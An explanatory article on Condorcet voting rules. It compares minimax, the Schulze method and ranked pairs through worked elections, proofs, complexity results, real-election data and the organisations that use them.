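# The Schulze method and ranked pairs: how they choose winners, which axioms they satisfy, and when they overrule a majority

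## What is a Condorcet extension?

The Schulze method and ranked pairs are voting rules for elections with a single winner. Each voter ranks the candidates in order of preference, and both rules then compare the candidates two at a time, as if each pair had its own election. If one candidate beats each of the others in these head-to-head contests, both rules elect that candidate. The rules matter because sometimes no candidate beats all the others.

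The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced ranked pairs in 1987, and Markus Schulze proposed his method ten years later. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, counts more than 200 organisations that use it, including the Debian software project and the Spanish town of Silla, which adopted it for referendums. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *Split Cycle*, knew of no government elections that used a rule of this family.

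### From ballots to head-to-head contests

A strict ranking orders all the candidates without ties, while a tied ballot may rank some candidates equally. Voters produce ties mostly by stopping early, and Schulze follows the usual convention of treating the unranked candidates as tied for last, below every ranked candidate. Incomplete ballots are common. In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, which had three candidates apart from write-ins, about 56,000 of some 188,600 voters ranked only one candidate, according to figures in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023).

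The support for a over b, written N[a,b], is the number of voters who strictly prefer a to b. The margin of a over b is N[a,b] − N[b,a], and a beats b when the margin is positive. A voter who ranks the two equally adds to neither count.

If all n voters cast strict rankings, the two supports add up to n, so the margin equals 2N[a,b] − n and you can calculate the support from the margin or the reverse. This no longer works when voters rank candidates equally. Suppose that among 100 voters a beats b by 40 to 10, with 50 indifferent, while c beats d by 55 to 45. Then a wins by the larger margin (30 against 10), but c has the larger support (55 against 40). A rule that compares victories needs a measure of defeat strength to decide which is stronger. Schulze defines four. The two that matter most for tied ballots are the margin and winning votes, which counts only the voters on the winning side.

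To see all the contests at once, draw a dot for each candidate and an arrow from x to y whenever x beats y. This is the majority graph. A Condorcet winner is a candidate with an arrow to every other candidate, and a Condorcet loser is one who loses to every other candidate. An election has at most one of each, and it may have neither. The smallest example has three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
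|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 put a above b, voters 1 and 2 put b above c, and voters 2 and 3 put c above a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, and it occurs even though each voter ranks the candidates in a consistent order.

The Smith set extends the idea of a best candidate to elections with a cycle. It is the smallest non-empty set of candidates each of whom beats everyone outside it. It always exists, because the set of all candidates trivially qualifies and, of any two sets that qualify, one must contain the other. If neither contained the other, some candidate found only in the first set would both beat and lose to some candidate found only in the second. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. In the three-voter cycle, it contains all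 three candidates.

### Why instant runoff is not one

Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which American officials usually call ranked-choice voting, works in rounds. As McCune and Wilson (2026) define it in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, a candidate with more than half of the first-place votes wins. If no one has more than half, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, the remaining candidates move up on the affected ballots, and the votes are counted again. A ballot is no longer counted once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated.

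Take 100 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | a | b | c |
| 35 | c | b | a |
| 20 | b | a | c |

Here b beats a by 55 to 45, because the second and third groups both put b above a, and b beats c by 65 to 35. So b is the Condorcet winner. But b has only 20 first places, against 45 for a and 35 for c, so IRV eliminates b in the first round, before any contest between a and b. The 20 ballots pass to a, who wins against c by 65 to 35.

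The Alaska election followed the same pattern. Nick Begich had the fewest first-place votes and was eliminated first, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. But adding up the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune tabulate puts Begich ahead of Palin by about 101,000 to 64,000 and ahead of Peltola by about 88,000 to 79,000. Such cases are rare, and, ties aside, IRV cannot elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner has to beat another candidate head-to-head in the final round.

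### What the definition leaves open

A Condorcet extension is a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. IRV is not a Condorcet extension, because on the 100-voter profile it does not elect b, the Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet extension can choose any winner when there is no Condorcet winner, so extensions differ only in how they treat those cases. Foley and Maskin (2025), a law professor and an economist who favour Condorcet voting, give an example in which x beats y by 66 to 34, y beats z by 69 to 31, and z beats x by 65 to 35. An old rule proposed by the economist Duncan Black uses the Borda count in such cases, which here gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The totals are 201 for x, 203 for y and 196 for z, so Black's rule elects y.

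Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat, meaning the largest margin by which any rival beats them, is smallest. The worst defeats are 30 for x, 32 for y and 38 for z, so minimax elects x. In symbols, it elects the candidate a for whom the largest value of N[b,a] − N[a,b], taken over all rivals b, is smallest. If there is a Condorcet winner, that value is negative for the winner and positive for everyone else, so minimax is a Condorcet extension.

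With three candidates, this is close to what the Marquis de Condorcet recommended. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher described majority cycles and proposed resolving a three-way cycle by dropping the verdict with the smallest majority and keeping the other two. According to *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), the problem then remained obscure for nearly 150 years, until Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950.

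Minimax has an obvious appeal, since it seems to overrule as few voters as possible. Schulze's account of why theorists turned against it lists three objections, and one small profile is enough to show them all. Fifteen voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | a > b > c > d |
| 2 | a > c > d > b |
| 2 | a > d > b > c |
| 3 | b > c > d > a |
| 3 | c > d > b > a |
| 3 | d > b > c > a |

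Nine of the fifteen voters rank a last, and a loses to each of the others by 9 to 6, a margin of 3. The others form a cycle in which b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 10 to 5, a margin of 5. Minimax elects a because its worst defeat is the smallest.

This winner is the Condorcet loser and lies outside the Smith set, {b, c, d}. J. H. Smith raised that objection in 1973.

Tideman's 1987 complaint concerned clones. A clone set is a group of candidates whom every voter places alike relative to each outsider. Here b, c and d form a clone set because every ballot ranks a either above all three or below all three. If c and d are removed from the ballots, b beats a by 9 to 6. When all three run, a wins, so the majority's side loses the election by nominating three similar candidates instead of one.

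The mathematician Donald Saari raised the third objection in 1994. If every ballot is reversed, a beats each rival by 9 to 6 and is the Condorcet winner. Minimax therefore elects a again, which means it picks the same candidate as both the best and the worst.

Some researchers still defend minimax. Darlington (2018) reports that it won five quite different simulation studies, and argues that there are good reasons to ignore all the anomalies that theorists hold against it. Brandt (2025), in *Voting Among Three Candidates*, defends it only for elections with exactly three candidates. Ties aside, none of the three faults can occur with fewer than four candidates. Schulze presents his own method as a slight modification of minimax that removes all three, and the two almost always agree in simulations.

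### How often there is no Condorcet winner

If three voters rank three candidates at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings, or one in 18, produce a cycle and so have no Condorcet winner (*The Australian Vote*, 2025). In *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, Pittel (2025) shows that when a fixed odd number of voters rank at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of candidates grows.

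Real voters do not rank at random. The largest recent count comes from Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*:

| Source of the ballots | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia, state and mayoral | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls on one free voting site | 22,309 | 5,884 |

In the first three rows that is 16 elections out of 1,936, under one per cent. Some of the 1,936 were easy cases, because a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first is always the Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin leave such elections out and still find a Condorcet winner in 183 of 185 American contests and 154 of 155 in New South Wales. The one New South Wales contest without a Condorcet winner, a mayoral race, does not appear in Todd and Volić's count, but one election makes little difference.

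The two American exceptions were local. In Oakland's 2022 school board race, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Minimax elects Hutchinson, as IRV did. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls this the first documented case of such a cycle in which voters could rank every candidate. In the other exception, a 2021 council race in Minneapolis, voters could rank only three of the five candidates. Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. IRV elected Worlobah. By those margins minimax elects Arab, who lost only to Worlobah, although Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the minimax winner.

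The usual explanation for the rarity of cycles is that politics has a left and a right. Suppose the candidates stand along a line and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Black proved in 1948 that a Condorcet winner then exists. The winner is the median voter's favourite. Everyone whose favourite is that candidate or someone further left prefers that candidate to anyone further right, and those voters are a majority. The same argument works against candidates further left. Real electorates fit this model only roughly, but that seems to be enough to make cycles rare.

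Surveys show a similar pattern. Barbaro and Kurella converted voters' ratings of parties and candidates, from surveys around 253 national elections in 59 countries, into rankings and looked for cycles. They found one, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to match how people had voted. They also cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that beat every other outright, though each had at least one that no other party beat. So strict Condorcet winners may be less common among parties than among candidates for reasons other than cycles.

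Foley and Maskin caution that the ballot evidence comes from elections that did not use a Condorcet rule. A different rule might change how people vote and, perhaps more seriously, who decides to stand.

By contrast, 26 per cent of the online polls had no Condorcet winner. The share with cycles is lower, because with few voters a tie between two options can also leave no option that beats all the others. The polls with a Condorcet winner had, on average, nine options and 33 ballots, which is much closer to a committee or club vote than to a state election. Committees and clubs are also where people use Condorcet extensions today, and there the choice between extensions can decide the result.

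## How does the Schulze method pick a winner?

Suppose b beats a, a beats c, and c beats b. Supporters of b can point to b's direct victory over a, but supporters of a can reply that a beats c, who beats b. In a majority cycle, every candidate has a claim of this kind against every other, and the Schulze method compares the strength of these claims.

### Paths and their strength

A path from a to b is a sequence of different candidates that begins with a and ends with b, and each step from one candidate to the next is a link. If strength means margin, the strength of the link from x to y is the margin of x over y, which is negative when x loses to y. The strength of a path is the strength of its weakest link, so a path whose links have margins of 30, 2 and 25 has strength 2.

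There may be many paths from a to b. Schulze writes P[a,b] for the strength of the strongest one:

P[a,b] = the maximum, over all paths from a to b, of the smallest margin on the path

Candidate a disqualifies b when P[a,b] is larger than P[b,a]. A candidate wins if no other candidate disqualifies it. Defeat strength can also be measured in ways other than the margin, and the usual measures all give the same result on strict rankings.

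In Foley and Maskin's cycle, x beats y by a margin of 32, y beats z by 38 and z beats x by 30. The direct path from x to y has strength 32. The best path back goes through z and has strength 30, the smaller of 38 and 30, so x disqualifies y. The best path from x to z goes through y and has strength 32, while the direct link from z to x has strength 30, so x disqualifies z too and wins. In any three-way cycle with unequal margins, the winner is the candidate with the narrowest defeat, as under minimax.

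If one candidate beats all the others, that candidate's direct links to them are all positive, while every path back ends with a losing link and so has negative strength. A Condorcet winner therefore disqualifies every other candidate, which makes the method a Condorcet extension. Similar reasoning shows that the method rejects the Condorcet loser that minimax elects in the fifteen-voter election. In that election, a loses to b, c and d by 3 each, so every path out of a starts with a link of −3. The direct links from b, c and d to a have strength 3, so all three disqualify a.

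### An election with 21 voters

Schulze's first example has four candidates and 21 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 8 | a > c > d > b |
| 2 | b > a > d > c |
| 4 | c > d > b > a |
| 4 | d > b > a > c |
| 3 | d > c > b > a |

The pairwise matrix gives the number of voters who prefer the candidate in the row to the candidate in the column:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 8 | 14 | 10 |
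| b | 13 | – | 6 | 2 |
| c | 7 | 15 | – | 12 |
| d | 11 | 19 | 9 | – |

Everyone loses to somebody, so there is no Condorcet winner. In order of margin, the six victories are d over b (17), c over b (9), a over c (7), b over a (5), c over d (3) and d over a (1). These are the strongest paths, with their strengths:

| From | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | a→c→b: 7 | a→c: 7 | a→c→d: 3 |
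| b | b→a: 5 | – | b→a→c: 5 | b→a→c→d: 3 |
| c | c→b→a: 5 | c→b: 9 | – | c→d: 3 |
| d | d→b→a: 5 | d→b: 17 | d→b→a→c: 5 | – |

An indirect path can be much stronger than a direct one. Candidate d beats a by one vote, but the path from d to a through b has strength 5, the smaller of d's 17-vote margin over b and b's 5-vote margin over a.

Comparing each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal gives the result. Only c beats d, and only by 3, so no path to d can be stronger than 3. The strongest paths from d to a, b and c have strengths 5, 17 and 5, so d disqualifies all three and wins. Among the rest, a disqualifies b and c by 7 to 5, and c disqualifies b by 9 to 5. The full ranking is d, a, c, b.

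This ranking overrules two majorities, the 12 voters to 9 who prefer c to d and the 13 to 8 who prefer b to a. The order c, d, b, a would overrule only one, but that majority, 14 to 7 for a over c, is larger than either of the others. Schulze's rule depends on how strong the majorities are, regardless of how many the final order overrules.

### Why a winner always exists

Unlike majority preference, disqualification cannot form a cycle. If a disqualifies b and b disqualifies c, then a disqualifies c. There is therefore always at least one candidate whom no other candidate disqualifies.

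The proof uses the fact that joining the strongest path from x to y to the strongest path from y to z gives a route from x to z whose weakest link is the weaker of the two paths' weakest links. If the route visits a candidate twice, you can cut out the loop, and removing links never makes the weakest one weaker. So for any three candidates x, y and z, P[x,z] is at least as large as the smaller of P[x,y] and P[y,z].

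Now assume that P[a,b] > P[b,a] and P[b,c] > P[c,b]. There are two cases.

Suppose first that P[a,b] is at least as large as P[b,c]. Joining the paths from a to b and from b to c gives P[a,c] ≥ P[b,c]. In the other direction, P[c,b] is at least the smaller of P[c,a] and P[a,b]. But P[a,b] is larger than P[c,b], so the smaller one must be P[c,a], and P[c,a] ≤ P[c,b]. Put together:

P[c,a] ≤ P[c,b] < P[b,c] ≤ P[a,c]

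If instead P[a,b] is smaller than P[b,c], the same two moves give:

P[c,a] ≤ P[b,a] < P[a,b] ≤ P[a,c]

Either way a disqualifies c.

It follows that somebody always wins. Suppose we start with any candidate, move to one who disqualifies them, and repeat. Because disqualification is transitive, each new candidate disqualifies everyone earlier in the chain, so nobody can appear twice. There are finitely many candidates, so the chain must end at someone whom nobody disqualifies. The argument also shows that every losing candidate is disqualified by some winner.

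Transitivity does not guarantee that the result can be written as an ordinary list with ties. In another of Schulze's examples, b disqualifies c, but a is level with both.

### Computing the result

Listing every path by hand soon becomes impossible, because the number of paths explodes as candidates are added. The standard method avoids this with an algorithm that Robert Floyd and Stephen Warshall published in 1962 for paths in general. It goes as follows:

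1. Fill a table with the direct strength of every link, in both directions.
2. Pick a candidate i as a possible stopover. For every pair of other candidates j and k, check whether going from j to i and then from i to k is stronger than the best path from j to k found so far. If it is, write the better value into the table.
3. Repeat this with every other candidate as the stopover.
4. Compare P[j,k] with P[k,j] for every pair.

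In the 21-voter election, the table starts with −9 for the path from b to c, −17 for b to d and −3 for d to c. With a as the stopover, these rise to 5, −1 and 1. With b as the stopover, the values for c to a, d to a and d to c all become 5. With c as the stopover, the value for a to b becomes 7, and the values for a to d and b to d become 3. Using d as the stopover changes nothing, and the table is finished after 24 checks.

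With m candidates there are m(m−1)(m−2) checks, so the time grows with the cube of m. Schulze warns that the outermost of the three loops must run over the stopover. Otherwise a single pass may miss some of the strongest paths. Counting the pairwise matrix, which has to be done first, takes time proportional to nm² for n voters.

Checking whether one particular candidate wins takes time proportional to m², because you need only the paths that start or end with that candidate. You can test the minimax winner first, since that candidate was also the Schulze winner in almost 99 per cent of the random elections in one simulation that Schulze cites.

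Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2021), in *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, showed how to compute all the winners from the pairwise matrix for m candidates in expected time of order m² log⁴ m. The fastest earlier method took about m^2.69 and relied on fast matrix multiplication, which can be impractical. The matrix has about m² entries, so there is almost no room for improvement. The gain is mostly theoretical for elections, though, because m² log⁴ m drops below m³ only beyond about 65,000 candidates, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms.

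The algorithm also gives a second description of the Schulze method. Sornat and colleagues delete the links one at a time, from weakest to strongest, and track which candidates can still reach each other. They start with any candidate as the provisional choice. Whenever deleting a link from u to v splits the group that contains the current choice, so that u can no longer reach v, they make v the new choice, because v can still reach everyone in the old group, while the candidates who dropped out of v's group can no longer reach v. When no links remain, the current choice is a winner.

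With the 21 voters, deleting the six losing links changes nothing, since every candidate can still reach every other through victories. Deleting the link from d to a, which has a margin of 1, also changes nothing, because d still reaches a through b. The next link deleted is from c to d, with a margin of 3. After that, no candidate can reach d, so d becomes the choice and remains so to the end.

This resembles minimax, which drops the weakest defeats until someone is unbeaten. But the Schulze method also keeps removing candidates who have fallen out of the leading group, after which their defeats no longer matter. In the fifteen-voter election, the three defeats of a are the weakest, so minimax drops them, which leaves a unbeaten. Under the Schulze method, a is already out, because a cannot reach b, c or d by any chain of victories.

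Counting the ballots to build the matrix may take longer than finding the winner from it. When there are about as many voters as candidates, the best counting method that Sornat and colleagues give takes time of about m^2.69. They also prove that this step is as hard as a known problem about pairs of number tables, which is to count how often the entries in a row of one table are no larger than the matching entries in a column of the other. The two are related because N[x,y] is the number of voters who give x a smaller rank number than y. In 30 years of trying, no one had solved the table problem in much less than r^2.5 steps for tables with r rows and columns. A related result makes it unlikely that methods that look for a winner without building the matrix are much faster.

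### When several winners remain

In the fifteen-voter election, b, c and d form a cycle with three equal margins of 5. The strongest path from any one of them to any other has strength 5, so no candidate disqualifies any of the three, and all three are winners by the basic definition.

Two winners can remain only if some links are equally strong. Suppose all links had different strengths and a and b both won. Neither disqualifies the other, so the strongest path from a to b is exactly as strong as the strongest path from b to a, and the two paths must share the same weakest link. Call it the link from c to d. On the path from b to a, every link after d is stronger than this one, so P[d,a] is larger than its strength. But no path from a to d can be stronger than the link from c to d. If one were, extending it along the path from d to b would give a path from a to b stronger than the strongest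 one, which is impossible. So d disqualifies a, which contradicts the assumption that a won.

Large electorates therefore rarely produce ties for first place. Schulze proves that, for a fixed number of candidates, the share of possible elections without a unique winner tends to zero as the number of voters grows. In a committee of fifteen, ties are still likely enough to matter.

If several winners remain, one extra ballot can always make any one of them the only winner. In one of Schulze's examples, with 23 voters, a and c both remain. Adding the ballot a > c > d > b elects a, and adding c > d > a > b elects c.

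His proof shows how to construct such a ballot quickly, but the same kind of calculation helps a voter who wants to manipulate the result. In *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013) proved that a group of any size that knows all the other ballots can efficiently work out whether it can make its favourite win, and how to vote if so. They also point out that an organiser can use the same calculation to determine when enough votes have come in to declare the winner.

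To break ties, Schulze recommends going through the ballots in random order to rank links of equal strength. Among these links, those the first voter agrees with rank highest, followed by those on which the voter is indifferent, then those the voter opposes. The second ballot separates any links that are still tied, and so on. If ties remain after the last ballot, a random order of the candidates settles them. If an organisation's chair has the casting vote, the chair's ballot goes first.

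In the fifteen-voter example, suppose the first ballot drawn is a > b > c > d. This voter agrees that b should beat c and that c should beat d, but not that d should beat b. The link from d to b therefore becomes the weakest, and b wins. In this election, the drawn voter's favourite among b, c and d always wins. Each is the favourite on five ballots, so they have equal chances, as they would if the tie were broken by drawing lots. Schulze prefers the longer procedure because it preserves the method's other properties, including its resistance to clones.

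Two candidates lower down the ranking can tie even when all the links differ in strength, if the strongest paths between them have the same weakest link. Schulze's rule is then to ignore that link for that pair, compute the strongest paths again, and repeat until one candidate is ahead.

### From a mailing list to 200 organisations

Schulze first shared his proposal with people interested in the mathematics of elections, and the first public discussion took place on the Election-Methods mailing list in 1997 and 1998. The transitivity proof dates from those years. He published it again in 2003 and 2011, and the 2011 paper added the proof that a single ballot can break any tie.

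The Schulze method has many other names, including beatpath, path voting and Schwartz sequential dropping. Schulze objects that these describe particular ways of computing the result rather than the method itself. Schwartz sequential dropping refers to the Schwartz set. A candidate belongs to this set if, whenever a chain of victories leads from another candidate to them, a chain also leads back. You drop the weakest defeat within the set, work out the set again, and repeat until no defeats are left inside it.

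Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, chose a wording of this kind. *Current A.6 draft* (2002), a proposal circulated on its voting list that November, builds the Schwartz set from the defeats that have not yet been dropped. It places unranked options below all ranked ones, and the default option wins if too few people vote. According to Schulze, Debian's members adopted the method in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. This date fits the project's own record, which shows that it ratified version 1.1 of its constitution on 21 June (Debian, 2003).

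Other software projects followed, including Gentoo in 2005 and Ubuntu and KDE in 2008. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used the method for its board elections in 2008, 2009 and 2011. Political parties then adopted it, including the Pirate Parties of Sweden and Germany, the Five Star Movement in Italy in 2013 and Podemos in Spain in 2017. In 2013 Gaspers and colleagues called it "arguably the most widespread Condorcet voting method in use today".

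In the October 2026 version of his paper, Schulze puts the combined membership of the 200-odd organisations at more than four million, and writes that the method is more widespread than all other Condorcet methods together. The membership total is a poor guide to how many people vote this way. The five largest organisations he lists are Podemos, the engineering society IEEE, a Swedish student union, the Swedish Tourist Association and the Swedish Kennel Club, which together have almost two million members. IEEE uses the method to manage the reviewing of conference papers and to elect conference chairs, which involves only some of its 486,000 members. The three Swedish bodies are on the list because they use VoteIT, an online decision tool that includes the method. The number of organisations is probably a better guide, and most of them are associations, software projects and student bodies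 rather than governments.

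## How does ranked pairs pick a winner, and when does it disagree with Schulze?

The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time by the best path between them. Ranked pairs builds a single order of all the candidates, starting from the strongest majorities. Tideman's 1987 procedure has four steps:

1. List the pairwise victories from strongest to weakest.
2. Lock the strongest victory, which means that its winner must finish above its loser.
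3. Go down the list and lock each further victory, unless it would close a cycle with victories already locked. In that case, skip it.
4. Elect the candidate at the top of the resulting order.

The 21-voter election has six victories, all of different strength:

| Victory | Votes | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| d over b | 19–2 | 17 | lock |
| c over b | 15–6 | 9 | lock |
| a over c | 14–7 | 7 | lock |
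| b over a | 13–8 | 5 | skip, because a is already above b through c |
| c over d | 12–9 | 3 | lock |
| d over a | 11–10 | 1 | skip, because a is already above d through c |

Only one order fits the four locked victories: a, c, d, b. Ranked pairs therefore elects a, while the Schulze method ranks the candidates d, a, c, b and elects d.

When no pair is tied, ranked pairs always produces a complete order, because for any two candidates you either lock the victory of one over the other or skip it when a chain of locked victories already runs the opposite way. A Condorcet winner has no defeats to lock, so nobody can finish above them. As Aazami and Bray (2025) point out in *p-Orderings*, each candidate also beats the one directly below. Suppose instead that x stood directly above y although y beat x. You would have skipped y's victory because of a locked chain from x to y. That chain would have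 to pass through a candidate ranked between them, but there is none.

### Which majorities each method overrules

Both orders overrule b's victory over a (margin 5). Ranked pairs also overrules d's victory over a (margin 1), whereas Schulze's order overrules c's victory over d (margin 3). If the aim is to rank all four candidates, ranked pairs does better.

The comparison changes if only the winner matters. The ranked pairs winner, a, loses to b by 5 and to d by 1. The Schulze winner, d, loses only to c, by 3. If two voters switched from preferring c over d to preferring d over c, d would be the Condorcet winner, while a would need three voters to switch in its favor against b and one against d.

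Schulze makes this a requirement and extends it from single candidates to groups. The worst defeat of a group is the largest margin by which any outsider beats any member, and the winner should come from a group whose worst defeat is as small as possible. In the 21-voter election, that group is d alone. In the fifteen-voter election from the first section, it is {b, c, d}, because a, the only outsider, loses to all three by 3, which makes the group's worst defeat −3. Minimax elects a, the Condorcet loser, because it compares only single candidates. This requirement is the only one of the 18 criteria in Schulze's comparison table on which his method and ranked pairs differ, though he chose the criteria.

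A supporter of ranked pairs can reply that Schulze's order conflicts with the reasoning behind it. The Schulze method puts d above c because of the path from d through b and a to c, which has strength 5. The middle step of that path is b's victory over a, but the final order has a above b. Ranked pairs avoids this conflict because it never relies on a victory it has skipped.

Zavist and Tideman turned this into an exact test in 1989, which Brill and Fischer restate in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*. Whenever an order ranks x above y, it must contain a chain of steps down from x to y, each with a margin at least as large as y's margin over x. Ranked pairs can produce exactly the orders that pass this test. The order a, c, d, b ranks a above b although b beats a by 5, but this pair meets the condition because a beats c by 7 and c beats b by 9. Schulze's order ranks d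 above c although c beats d by 3. The only chain down that order from d to c goes through a, and d beats a by only 1, so ranked pairs cannot produce it.

The two methods can disagree more sharply than this. Aazami and Bray illustrate ranked pairs with four candidates and these margins:

| Victory | Margin |
|---|---|
| A over C | 11 |
| C over D | 9 |
| D over A | 7 |
| B over C | 5 |
| B over D | 3 |
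| A over B | 1 |

Ranked pairs skips only D's victory over A, so the order is A, B, C, D and A wins. B loses only to A, by a margin of 1, and would be the Condorcet winner if a single voter swapped the two. The Schulze method elects B, because the path from B through C and D to A has strength 5 and no path to B can be stronger than 1. Minimax also elects B.

The order A, B, C, D overrules only one majority. Any order with B on top must overrule both A's victory over B and one of the victories in the cycle between A, C and D, the smallest of which is 7. So A, B, C, D is the best order, although B has the smallest defeat of any candidate. I would find it hard to justify electing A to a single office, since the order below the winner has no effect. The case for ranked pairs is much stronger for a shortlist or a ranked list of projects.

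### A family of rules that ends in ranked pairs

Aazami and Bray generalise the argument about orders. For any order of the candidates, take the margins that it overrules, raise each one to the power p, and add them up. The order with the smallest total is the p-ordering. When p is close to zero, every overruled margin counts as roughly 1, so the rule minimises the number of overruled majorities, which gives what is called a Slater order. At p = 1 it minimises their total size, which gives the Kemeny order. Three orders of the 21-voter election show how the choice of p matters:

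| Order | Overruled margins | Total, p near 0 | Total, p = 1 | Total, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, d, b, a | 7 | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| a, c, d, b (ranked pairs) | 5, 1 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| d, a, c, b (Schulze) | 5, 3 | 2 | 8 | 34 |

The Slater order is c, d, b, a. When p is about 0.76 or more, the ranked pairs order has the smallest total. Schulze's order is never the p-ordering here, because it overrules a margin of 3 where ranked pairs overrules a margin of 1. In the election with A, B, C and D, the p-ordering is A, B, C, D for every p.

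Aazami and Bray prove that, if all the margins are different and none is zero, the p-ordering is the ranked pairs order for every sufficiently large p. Once p is large enough, the pth power of each margin is greater than the pth powers of all the smaller margins combined, so overruling one majority is penalized more than overruling all the smaller ones. The best order therefore follows the locking procedure: it keeps the strongest victory, then the next, and so on, giving up a victory only when it conflicts with stronger ones already kept.

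The p required depends on the election, so no single value gives ranked pairs everywhere. Taking the limit and minimising only the largest overruled margin isn't enough either, because several orders may tie. In the 21-voter election, for example, the ranked pairs order and Schulze's order both have a largest overruled margin of 5.

Aazami and Bray show that the cost of overruling a majority must be a constant times a power of its margin if the cost depends only on the margin, varies continuously, never falls as the margin grows, and leaves the result unchanged when every ballot is copied ten times. This is a good reason to choose ranked pairs if you want a ranking of the candidates and care most about large majorities. The theorem does not help with choosing a single winner, and it does not cover elections with clones, because clones always produce equal margins.

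### When victories are equally strong

In the fifteen-voter election, b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 5. Whichever two victories you lock first, you have to skip the third. So b wins if you leave d's victory over b until last, c wins if you leave b's victory over c until last, and d wins if you leave c's victory over d until last.

Equal margins do not always affect the result. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues) gives an example with 11 voters in which two victories have a margin of 7 and two others a margin of 3. All four can be locked in without creating a cycle, so their order makes no difference, and both methods elect the same candidate. *The River Method* (2025) notes that equal margins are rare when there are many voters.

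Tideman's original rule elected every candidate who wins under some order of the tied victories. In the fifteen-voter election, these are b, c and d. Brill and Fischer proved that deciding whether a given candidate is one of these winners is NP-complete, so no method can always do it quickly unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

The proof translates logical formulas into elections. Each true-or-false variable becomes four candidates in a cycle, with margins of 4, 2, 4 and 2. Ranked pairs locks the two victories by 4 first, which leaves room for only one of the two victories by 2. The tie-break between those two decides whether the variable is true or false. Each condition in the formula becomes a candidate who beats the same special candidate by 2. The special candidate can win only if all these victories would close cycles, and some way of breaking the ties achieves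 this exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a classic hard problem.

Finding one winner is easy, since you can fix any order for the ties and run the procedure. Finding all of them gets hard as the number of candidates grows. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with only eight voters, when the number of candidates is unlimited. With four candidates there are only six pairs to put in order, so a computer can try all 720 orders.

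Fixing the tie-breaking order in advance is easy, but it favours some candidates over others. If there are two candidates and two voters who disagree, for example, the fixed order alone decides the winner. *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) argues that an arbitrary or random tie-break should not settle a democratic election, and develops practical algorithms for finding every candidate who wins under some tie-breaking order.

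Zavist and Tideman changed the rule because they found in 1989 that electing every candidate who wins under some tie-break violates independence of clones, the property Tideman had designed ranked pairs to satisfy. Their version takes the tie-break from one voter's ranking. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) describes the steps. Within each pair, the candidate whom the voter prefers goes first. The pairs are then sorted by the voter's ranking of their first members, and pairs with the same first member are sorted by their second.

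Breaking ties with a drawn ballot can elect that voter's last choice, so the ballot does not work like a casting vote. Suppose the ballot drawn in the fifteen-voter election is a > b > c > d. The three tied pairs then come in the order {b, c}, {b, d}, {c, d}. You lock b over c, then d over b, and skip c over d, so d wins even though the drawn voter ranks d last. With the same ballot, Schulze's tie-break elects b.

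The river method, which the mathematician Jobst Heitzig proposed, stays easy to compute when there are ties. It works like ranked pairs but also skips any victory over a candidate who already has a locked defeat. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) gives a fast algorithm that finds every candidate who can win under some tie-break. In the 21-voter election, the river method elects d, as the Schulze method does.

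### What the ties cost in practice

Maushagen and colleagues suggest that ranked pairs may be so little used because its winner depends heavily on how ties are handled. Their guess is plausible, because equal margins are common in the committees and clubs that use Condorcet extensions. The Schulze method also needs a tie-break when margins are equal, but a computer can quickly find which candidates are tied. Debian probably also influenced other software projects by choosing the Schulze method.

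The online voting service CIVS offers five ways of resolving cycles, including the Schulze method, minimax (the default) and two versions of ranked pairs. One version breaks ties at random, so the ballots alone do not determine the result. CIVS warns that whoever controls the random draw could repeat it until they like the outcome. The other version uses no randomness. It keeps a victory unless that would close a cycle with strictly stronger victories, so equally strong victories can form a cycle together. In the fifteen-voter election, it would keep all three victories and leave b, c and d tied.

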